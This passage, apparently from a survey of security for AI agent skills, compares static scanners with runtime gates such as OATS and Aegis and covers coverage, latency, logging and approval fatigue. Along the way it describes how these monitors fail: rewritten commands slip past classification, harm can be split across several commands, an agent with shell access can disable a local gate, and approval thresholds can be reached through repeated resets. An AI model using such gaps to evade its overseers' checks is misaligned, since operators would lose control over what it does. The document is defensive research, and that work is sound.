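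One publisher, oomol, accounted for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats the same installer command across its catalogue. The other 199 came from 134 publishers, most of which had only one each. The practice is therefore fairly widespread, but it reflects far fewer than 705 independent decisions.

Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 by hand. They judged that 92 did give the instruction in question and found no sign of malice in any of those 92. Only one person did the checking, and read only the commands shown in the documentation, so a well-hidden attack could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the results suggest that the scanners had correctly found no malice in most of these skills. But a finding of no malice doesn't establish whether a bank should let an agent run the commands.

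Of all 66,192 skills, Taneja and Weber's detector flagged 1,412, and at least one of the registry's checks flagged 35,361. If the two kinds of flag were unrelated, 754 skills would be expected to have both, but only 680 did. A clean scan therefore gives almost no indication of whether a skill contains one of these instructions.

### How OATS classifies a command

Taneja and Weber propose checking each command when the agent is about to run it. Their tool is the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), which their company, Pheo, develops and sells. It works as follows:

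1. The agent's software sends OATS each command before running it.
2. OATS compares the text with rules for 33 classes of action, such as reading credentials, changing business code, or downloading and running a program. The rules take account of word order, so a web address counts only if it is where the command would use it.
3. If several classes match, OATS chooses the most severe. If none match, it assigns a general class for shell commands.
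4. OATS checks the operator's policy and the past approvals for that class on the resource in question, such as a code repository. It then allows the command, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it. The 13 most severe classes can never earn automatic approval.

OATS classifies commands without using a language model, so a given version always puts the same command in the same class. It doesn't read a skill's description, so a reassuring one cannot influence the result.

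OATS reads only the agent's commands, so like other such monitors, it would probably detect nothing unusual in the command that starts the "prepare" script from the earlier example. An operator who lets the general class run unattended would allow the theft.

OATS also sometimes raises false alarms. In one case it classed a command as destructive because of text the agent was writing to a new file. When Taneja and Weber tested it on commands rewritten without changing their effect, OATS recognised only 52% of them, averaged across the types of rewriting.

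They also describe harm that a command gate would miss but a scanner might catch, such as when a skill always sends messages to a recipient its author chose. They therefore recommend using OATS alongside scanners.

### The commands an agent actually runs

A scanner reads the commands in a skill's documentation, but the agent may write different ones. To measure the difference, Taneja and Weber had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documentation of 39 skills. They used OATS to classify the agent's 144 commands and the code blocks in the documentation.

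| The agent's command | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied exactly from the documentation** | 2 | 1.4% |
| **Worded differently, but in a class found in the code blocks** | 92 | 63.9% |
| **In a class not found in any code block** | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent added checks, changed options and split single steps into several. A security rule that allowed only commands copied from the documentation would therefore have blocked almost every command the agent ran.

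The 34.7% matters more for scanning, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 commands belonged to the general class and none was more severe than what the skill had documented. For example, if a skill's only code block runs an installer, even a harmless command that checks the installed version counts as a new class. The 50 commands came from 14 of the 39 skills.

The comparison also leaves out the skills' prose and scripts, so a scanner that read everything might have anticipated more of the commands. But every skill in the experiment had passed all of ClawHub's checks, and the reassuring result may not apply to malicious skills, whose developers have a reason to make the documentation look safer than the commands it leads to.

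### A live test of the gate

In another experiment, Taneja and Weber chose 54 skills that the registry had rated clean but whose documentation included an action from one of the 13 most severe classes. They told an agent to install each skill and confirm that it worked, with a limit of four turns. The agent issued commands for 53 of the skills. It attempted a severe action in 23 of those runs (43%), and OATS stopped it every time.

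The perfect score mainly shows that OATS reliably stops the commands it recognises as forbidden. The experiment used OATS's classifications to decide both which commands counted as forbidden and which ones to stop. If OATS had misclassified a forbidden command as an ordinary one, the experiment would not have recorded an attempt.

An earlier version of the experiment found only 4 attempts in 54 runs. Taneja and Weber think this was mainly because the agent's commands did not run, so it spent its turns checking its tools and never reached the installation. Runtime results can therefore depend as much on whether the test environment works as on the skill.

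Taneja and Weber multiply the 705 skills by the 92% precision and the 43% attempt rate to estimate that about 281 would lead an agent to attempt a forbidden action. But the experiment used only one skill per publisher, and one publisher released 72% of the 705. The estimate could be far off if agents almost always or almost never run that publisher's installer.

### Mistakes that agents work around

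Skills often contain mistakes as well as forbidden instructions, and a scanner that reports every mistake may overstate the harm. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within skills or between a skill and its environment. One chart-drawing skill, for example, named two different versions of the same library. They confirmed 1,182 contradictions across 575 skills, about two-thirds of which had at least one.

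They then built 49 tasks, each designed to make an agent encounter one contradiction. For each task, they prepared a repaired skill that changed as little of the original as possible. Three models did every task three times with each version, producing 441 pairs of runs. Ordinary software checked the finished work.

| Outcome with the original skill | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All |
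|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the mistake and failed a check** | 44 | 35 | 18 | 97 |
| **Encountered the mistake but recovered** | 40 | 33 | 82 | 155 |
| **Failed a related check with either version** | 40 | 43 | 20 | 103 |
| **Other outcomes, mostly no use or no effect** | 23 | 36 | 27 | 86 |
| **Total pairs** | 147 | 147 | 147 | 441 |

In just 22% of the pairs, the mistake led to a failure that the repair prevented. Repairs raised the average share of passed checks by 13.6 percentage points for Haiku, 8.5 for Qwen and 2.3 for DeepSeek. All three models nearly always read the skill, so the difference between them came from how they responded to the mistake.

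Agents were most often misled when the documentation described something the code could not do, which accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. They did better when the documentation and code gave conflicting descriptions of the same behaviour. In 28 of the 103 pairs where both versions failed, the repaired skill failed more of the related checks than the unrepaired one.

The share of mistakes that cause failure is probably lower than 22% in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to trigger those mistakes. They tested only 49 of the 1,182 contradictions, and chose those 49 partly because they were easy to trigger and check.

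The study measured failed tasks, which can be a poor guide to security harm. In *AgentTrap*, agents often completed the user's task and also carried out the attack, so a check of the finished work could have found nothing wrong. Recovery is also less useful against an attack, because an agent can replace a wrong library version but cannot take back a password it has sent.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts the vulnerabilities that experts confirm in a skill's code separately from those that a sandbox test or a live agent can exploit. It also warns that its exact exploitation rates are specific to its test setup.

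### Why the studies seem to disagree

Taneja and Weber suggest that scanners pass too much, while Fan and colleagues suggest that static findings can overstate the danger. Both can be right because they were looking for different things. Suppose that meeting-notes has the agent download and run a genuine installer for a PDF converter, and that its documentation wrongly promises to keep tables intact. A reviewer could correctly give four different assessments:

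| What the reviewer looks for | Assessment of meeting-notes |
|---|---|
| **Malice** | Nothing wrong |
| **Capability** | High, because it downloads and runs code |
| **Permission** | Acceptable to a student, forbidden at a bank |
| **Defects** | A false promise about tables |

If a researcher compared a malware scanner with a permission gate on this skill and counted their disagreement as an error, the scanner would look inaccurate because it didn't enforce a rule it was never given.

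Despite these differences, two of the studies tested several models and both found that the same skills affected them very differently. Depending on the model, between 17 and 75 of 91 attacks succeeded in the plain setting of *AgentTrap*, and between 12% and 30% of runs in the study by Fan and colleagues failed because the model followed a mistake. A scan of the files alone cannot show this variation, because it gives one verdict for all the models.

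A skill's files also usually contain more than one run will use, so reading them tends to find problems that never cause harm, and a short test tends to miss problems that could. None of the four studies shows that runtime monitoring can replace scanning. Pandey and colleagues found far more signs of malice by reading skills than by running them, although they had not confirmed most of those flags.

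### What a fair comparison would need

In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) came closer to a fair comparison by using one definition of malice throughout. They tested six scanner configurations and their own sandbox method on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. These are the results for their method, the most accurate scanner, and a version of that scanner that uses a language model.

| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
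|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox test** | 88% | 8% |
| **Most accurate scanner** | 70% | 12% |
| **Same scanner with a language model** | 98% | 90% |

With only 50 malicious skills, the 95% intervals for the first two detection rates overlap, at roughly 76–94% and 56–81%. The sandbox method is also only partly a runtime method, because it uses a scanner's findings to plan its tests and counts a skill as malicious if the agent reads harmful code and refuses to run it.

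Lan and Xiao repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to avoid detection. The two scanners they tested soon missed all 20, while the sandbox method still caught at least 19. However, they selected the rewritten skills for their ability to get past scanners and did not optimise any against the sandbox method.

A fairer study would combine the strengths of several designs:

1. **Use one definition and neutral labels.** Labels based on a sandbox run favour runtime methods, because attacks that fail to run may never enter the test. When Guo and colleagues checked their generated attacks this way, 94.5% of the code attacks passed but only 75.8% of those written in prose. Labels based only on reading favour scanners in the same way. Reviewers could instead use both kinds of evidence without knowing the verdicts of the methods under test.
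2. **Read and run every skill in the sample.** Malicious skills are rare, so a random sample is inefficient. At the rate of 16 in 10,000 from the study by Liu and colleagues, 6,309 skills would include only about 10 malicious ones. Researchers could take many suspicious skills and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to match the registry.
3. **Include control runs.** The agent should do each task with and without the skill, several times and with more than one model. For a suspected defect, the repaired version used by Fan and colleagues is a better control, because it changes only the part in question.
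4. **Record whether the agent reached the suspicious step.** SkillSentry's "unresolved" label already does this.
5. **Compare detection at the same false-alarm rate.** The scanner that caught 98% of Lan and Xiao's malicious skills would be a poor choice for most registries, because it also flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

Producing the labels would take a lot of work. To lower the 2.1% limit from the review of 140 skills to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 skills and find no malicious ones.

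A fair test should also follow skills over time, since all four studies examined fixed copies. Researchers could save each skill at approval and again after every update for several months, while an agent kept using it. They could compare how well a single scan, a scan after every update and continuous monitoring handle the same changes. For each harmful update, they would record which method caught it and how much harm the agent had done by then.

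## Coverage, cost and delay in deployed systems

Registries and agent clients have set their scanning, update and monitoring practices without such a study. ClawHub rescans its skills every day, Claude Code updates many plugins automatically, and several products use gates that check an agent's actions before they run. Most of these gates cover only a minority of the ways an agent can act. A rule-based gate adds less than a tenth of a second to each action, so its main drawbacks are the interruptions it causes and the private data it records.

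### Daily rescans on ClawHub

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that OpenClaw was introducing daily rescans of every active skill on ClawHub to catch skills that were clean at first and later became malicious. The malicious change went unreported for 8 days in the postmark-mcp attack and 21 days in the Paperclip attack. Neither attack was on ClawHub, but a daily scan that recognised such a change would cut the delay to about a day.

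A rescan can also catch an unchanged skill if antivirus companies have learned about its malware since the last scan. But a rescan that reads only a skill's files would miss a change to an outside web page, like the one AIR made. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them.

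People can correct some of the scanners' errors. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that signed-in users can report a skill, and that ClawHub can hide it or put its publisher's later releases on hold. Owners can also request a rescan if they think ClawHub has wrongly flagged their skill.

A verdict protects users only if their software acts on it. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the OpenClaw client looks up the verdict on a community skill before each installation or update and refuses releases that ClawHub has marked malicious. If a release is marked for review, the client prints a link to the audit and continues. Official publishers are exempt, so the check would not stop a malicious release from a hijacked official account. The client can also install skills listed on skills.sh, where the Paperclip copies appeared. It fetches these at a fixed commit and labels them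 "Not scanned by ClawHub".

A user can run a command to look up the verdict on an installed version, but the command reads the stored result and does not start a new scan. OpenClaw also records hashes of the files it installs and uses them during updates to avoid overwriting a user's own edits.

### How agent clients handle updates

By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not those from community and other third-party marketplaces. It downloads updates after a session starts, but the session keeps using the versions it has already loaded. The user gets a notice and can load the new version immediately or wait until the next session, when it loads automatically. A malicious update could therefore reach a user within a day of normal work, and the notice would arrive after the download.

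Claude Code supports two kinds of pin, according to Anthropic. A plugin's author can set a version label, which holds the plugin at that version until the author changes the label. This keeps updates orderly but doesn't protect users from the author. The owner of a marketplace can also pin an entry to an exact commit, which identifies the plugin's content. Anthropic says the community marketplace does this for every plugin after an automated safety screening. Users then depend on the marketplace to check each new commit before changing the pin.

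Claude Code's Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide lists a "pending approval" status for MCP servers that come with a project. A server's tools can still change after it is approved. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts the protocol's change notices so that a server can update its tools without reconnecting. When a server's tool list changes, OpenClaw discards the copy it stored for the session and fetches the new list the next time it needs it. Both methods keep the agent's list current, but detecting a rug pull would still require pinning.

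Cursor relies more on review before delivery. Checking every plugin update by hand delays all updates, including security fixes, and takes more work as the marketplace grows.

Some package managers let users wait a day or more before installing a new release, in case somebody finds a problem. A three-day wait would have been long enough to catch the two malicious Python packages from the Paperclip attacker, which analysts identified within two hours. It would have been too short to catch postmark-mcp or the Paperclip skills. Waiting works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime.

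### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten main risks of agent skills. OpenClaw uses the list to guide ClawHub's audits, which look for problems such as exposed credentials, unsafe execution and skills with more power than they need. The list helps a reviewer decide what to look for in a skill's files, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular company should allow a particular action.

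The controls from NIST and the Center for Internet Security that Taneja and Weber cite are more relevant to the choice between scanning and monitoring. These controls limit scripts and software installation, and another NIST control restricts systems to authorised functions. A scan that finds no malware does not meet any of these requirements. An organisation also needs a way to enforce the limits, such as a list of approved extensions or a check that can block the agent's commands. NIST wrote its controls for computer systems in general, and Taneja and Weber note that auditors have no settled way to apply them to agents.

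### How many action paths a control covers

An agent can act by many routes, such as calling a remote tool or starting a program on the user's machine. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 such routes, which they call action paths, and count how many each type of control can check. A path counts as checked if actions on it pass a point where the control could evaluate them.

| Type of control | Checked | Depends on the setup | Blocked by other means | Not covered |
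|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gateway for remote tools** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| **Same gateway, other network access blocked** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| **Gateway for remote and local tools, other network access blocked** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| **Agent's own permission system** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| **Permission system plus a gateway** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| **Policy engine inside the agent's software** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
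| **Operating-system monitor** | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table counts paths rather than actions, so a gateway that checks one path could still cover an agent well if the agent does nearly all its work through remote tools. The figures also don't measure whether a control makes the right decision. An operating-system monitor covers the most paths but has the least information about what each action is for.

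Adding a gateway to the agent's permission system gives more detail about some calls but does not increase the number of paths checked. Controls above the operating system cannot check five of the 15 paths, even when they are all combined.

Most of these figures come from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the paths, repeating the same 15 actions under each type of control. They compared each control's log with an independent record from the operating system. The permission system with a gateway checked 7 of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. ActPlane, the operating-system monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, also checked 7, none of them tool calls. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15.

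ActPlane missed the tool calls because a monitor checks only the operations its developers have connected it to. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a monitor in that position could cover, and a real product may cover far fewer.

Most of the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage. They list the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex separately, because a sandbox blocks certain actions for every program inside it without evaluating each action. A sandbox without network access would stop the malicious meeting-notes script from uploading a password file even if no monitor detected the theft, but it would also stop the weather tool from working.

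OpenClaw used to check a web address before fetching it, but the destination could change between the check and the connection. It can now route traffic through a proxy, a program that applies the operator's rules at the moment of connection. The project acknowledges that some traffic can still bypass the proxy.

### What a gate on single actions can miss

A gate that checks each action separately cannot detect harm that arises only from a combination of actions. An operator may allow an agent to read a customer list and to send files to a supplier, but not to send the list to the supplier. OATS, the rule-based gate from Taneja and Weber, failed all three of their test cases in which the harm was spread over several commands. A gate could do better by tracking earlier actions, as Schneider's monitor does.

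Some harm involves no action that a gate could stop. Taneja and Weber describe skills that give an agent much more access to private data than their purpose requires, although no single action looks excessive. A scanner that compares a skill's access with its stated purpose is more likely to catch this. False information is another example. If the weather server reports a mild day during a storm, the agent can harm the user just by repeating the report.

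An agent with shell access may also be able to switch the gate off. OATS runs on the same machine as the agent, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that it has no defence against being disabled this way. It therefore falls short of Anderson's requirement that no unauthorised party can alter the monitor. OATS signs each record and links it to the previous one, which lets an operator detect later edits to the log but does not stop the agent from disabling the gate.

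Companies can install Claude Code plugins that employees cannot disable from the plugin menu, according to Anthropic. Protecting a monitor from the agent itself requires more, such as operating-system permissions that prevent the agent from tampering with the monitor or its settings.

### Time and storage

OATS took a median of 67.6 milliseconds to check each action, and 5% of checks took longer than 81.1 milliseconds. Starting the program took nearly all of that time, and classifying the command took about a millisecond at most. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, another rule-based gate. The two teams used different setups, so the figures do not show that Aegis has faster rules.

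A language model used as a judge takes longer because it has to process each action and its context. Nian and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds. The table shows the total daily delay for an agent that takes 500 actions a day, assuming a fast judge that needs two seconds per action.

| Check | Time per action | Time for 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Aegis** | 8.3 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
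| **OATS** | 67.6 milliseconds | 34 seconds |
| **Language-model judge** | 2 seconds (assumed) | 17 minutes |

Few users would notice the delay from either rule-based gate. A seventeen-minute delay may be acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but not when a person is waiting for the result. An operator can reduce the delay by sending the judge only the actions that fixed rules cannot settle. OpenClaw is adding an optional mode that does this and still involves people in some decisions.

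OATS also stores a record of about 12 kilobytes for every check, or 6 megabytes a day for an agent that takes 500 actions. Over 250 working days, that comes to 1.5 gigabytes for one agent and 1.5 terabytes for a thousand. Storage on that scale is affordable, but OATS slowed down as its records grew, from about 67 checks a second to fewer than 20 over the first 15,000 checks. An agent taking 500 actions a day would reach 15,000 checks in a month. Taneja and Weber kept the speed steady in their study by starting new record stores, and an operator could do the same.

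### Private data in the records

A useful log often has to contain the information the operator wants to protect. Aegis records each tool's name, the full input and the output. If an agent e-mails the minutes of a confidential meeting, the log may hold a second copy, which other employees or an intruder could read.

Leaving sensitive fields out of the log makes it safer but limits what an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never includes, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. An auditor can check that the minutes went only to approved recipients using the addresses without the text, but checking that the minutes contained no personal information requires the text or a reliable label made when the agent sent them. An operator can therefore avoid logging a lot of private data by choosing the rules first and recording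 only the fields they require.

If an operator logs only the fields that existing rules require, the log may lack a field needed to determine what a malicious skill stole. Short retention periods and restricted access limit the exposure of logged data without discarding the evidence immediately, but the evidence is still lost if the operator discovers the theft after deleting the log.

### False alarms and approval fatigue

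Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless tool calls (1.2%) and blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked test set. At the rate found in its own test, SHIELD would wrongly flag nearly 40 of 500 harmless calls, but the two tests used different calls and attacks.

Many interruptions occur because the operator's policy requires approval, not because the gate has made an error. In the live experiment by Taneja and Weber, OATS interrupted the agent 170 times while the agent tried out 53 skills, or 3.2 times per skill. The researchers examined 50 of the requests for approval and found that OATS had classified 49 of the commands correctly. At that rate, a person installing 20 skills would face about 64 interruptions, nearly all of them consistent with the policy.

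Letting ordinary shell commands run without approval would have removed 145 of the 170 interruptions, leaving about one interruption for every two skills. But it would also have let a malicious script like "prepare" start without a prompt.

Users may stop reading prompts when there are too many. OpenClaw reports that requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to a mode that approves everything. This is a developer's account of its own product, without figures. The count of 3.2 interruptions per skill reflects how much reading a strict gate requires, but does not measure how often fatigue leads people to approve something harmful.

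Developers have tried to reduce the number of prompts and make the rest more informative. OpenClaw's approval window highlights the programs inside a nested command, so the user does not have to find them. For users of OpenAI's models, OpenClaw offers Codex's Auto Review, in which a separate agent, instead of a person, reviews actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. This demands less of the user's attention, but it adds a model call, and the reviewing agent can make mistakes too.

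Taneja and Weber left two rules out of OATS partly to avoid approval fatigue. One flagged data sent to a fixed web address, and the other flagged passwords or keys written into a command. These rules matched 4.4% and 1.5% of the skills that had passed all of ClawHub's checks, mostly because ordinary programs do these things. But Taneja and Weber kept the rule for downloading and running a program, which matched 2.25% of the same skills. Their evidence for this decision is uneven because they had checked the precision of that rule by hand but had not checked the other two.

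### Blocking an action or finding it afterwards

The value of a late alarm depends on whether somebody can undo the action. If an agent deletes a paragraph from a document with saved versions, a reviewer can restore it the next day. If the agent sends a password to a stranger, the reviewer can change the password but cannot take back anything the stranger has already copied.

A monitor that only records actions is adequate for many edits and searches, and it never interrupts the work. For payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions, the check has to finish before the action starts. An operator could accept a two-second delay while a judge checks these actions, and review the rest in batches.

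Finding harm quickly matters even when nobody can undo it. If postmark-mcp's victims had reviewed their outgoing mail each evening, they could have limited the theft to one day's messages instead of eight days' worth. Nian and colleagues also point out that an investigator can work only with the evidence that survives. A gate that blocks actions can record details as it works that a later review could not recover.

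### How many clean runs justify less supervision

Operators often reduce supervision after an agent has behaved well for a while. OATS can stop requiring approval for a class of action after ten approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber use a standard formula to show that ten are too few.

Suppose an agent fails on each action with probability ε, and that the actions are independent. The chance of N clean actions in a row is

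(1 − ε)^N.

To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves possible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for ε. For ten clean actions,

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259, or 25.9%.

An agent that fails about a quarter of the time has a 5% chance of completing ten actions without a failure. A perfect agent would produce the same record, so ten clean actions do not show that an agent probably fails that often. If every failure rate were equally likely before the ten actions, the chance of failure on the eleventh would be 1 in 12 (about 8.3%).

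The same formula gives the number of clean actions needed to rule out a particular failure rate:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

For a failure rate of 1%, the result is 298.1, so the agent needs 299 clean actions. OATS resets the count to zero after each rejection, so reaching 299 usually takes more than 299 approvals. The last column shows the average number of approvals if the agent's true failure rate is the one in the first column.

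| Failure rate to rule out | Clean actions in a row | Average approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 202 |
| **5%** | 59 | 392 |
| **2%** | 149 | 965 |
| **1%** | 299 | 1,919 |
| **0.5%** | 598 | 3,807 |

A more reliable agent reaches 299 clean actions in a row sooner. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it needs about 349 approvals on average.

The resets also weaken the guarantee, because the 95% confidence applies to a single series of 299 actions. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean actions in a row if it can keep trying, and OATS would then stop asking. An operator can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance or by counting every failure in the agent's history.

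Even 299 clean actions may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave without supervision. An agent's actions are rarely independent, since it may do the same easy task 299 times. The record also contains only actions that a person approved. If the reviewer catches the bad ones, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work and cannot show what the agent would do without review. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would also average five failures a day.

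A clean record has another weakness for extensions, because it describes only the versions that the agent used, and a single update can make it irrelevant. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp were harmless, but the sixteenth was not. OATS keeps its count by resource and class of action, not by skill, so approvals earned with one skill also reduce supervision of the next. To make the record apply to a particular skill, an operator would have to count that skill's actions separately and restart the count after each change.

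### Choosing where to spend the effort

The checks differ in who has to run them. A registry can scan a skill once for all its users, while every organisation that wants a gate has to run its own and set its own rules. Users can also scan skills themselves with OpenClaw's free tool *ClawScan* (2026), which runs several scanners on the user's machine and passes their results to a judge.

| Check | Main cost | When it happens | What it examines | Who can run it |
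|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Install-time scan** | 0.04 seconds with fixed rules, about 5 seconds with a language model | Before installation | Files and instructions | Registry, organisation or user |
| **Repeat scan** | The same for each scan | After a change or on a schedule | Current files or tool definitions | Registry, organisation or user |
| **Hash comparison** | Very little computing, but somebody must review each change | Before an update or use | Whether the approved content has changed | Registry or client |
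| **Sandbox test** | About 2 to 3 minutes per skill | Usually before installation | Effects during the tasks tested | Registry or organisation |
| **Approval prompt** | The user's attention | Before an action | The details in the prompt | User |
| **Rule-based gate** | 8 to 68 milliseconds per action, plus records and false alarms | Before an action | Usually one command or tool call | Organisation or user |
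| **Language-model judge** | A second or more per action | Before or after an action | The action and any context supplied | Organisation or user |
| **Operating-system monitor** | Installation on every machine that runs an agent | During an action | Files, programs and connections | Organisation or user |
| **Log review** | Storage, privacy risk and reviewers' time | After an action | Whatever the log contains | Organisation |
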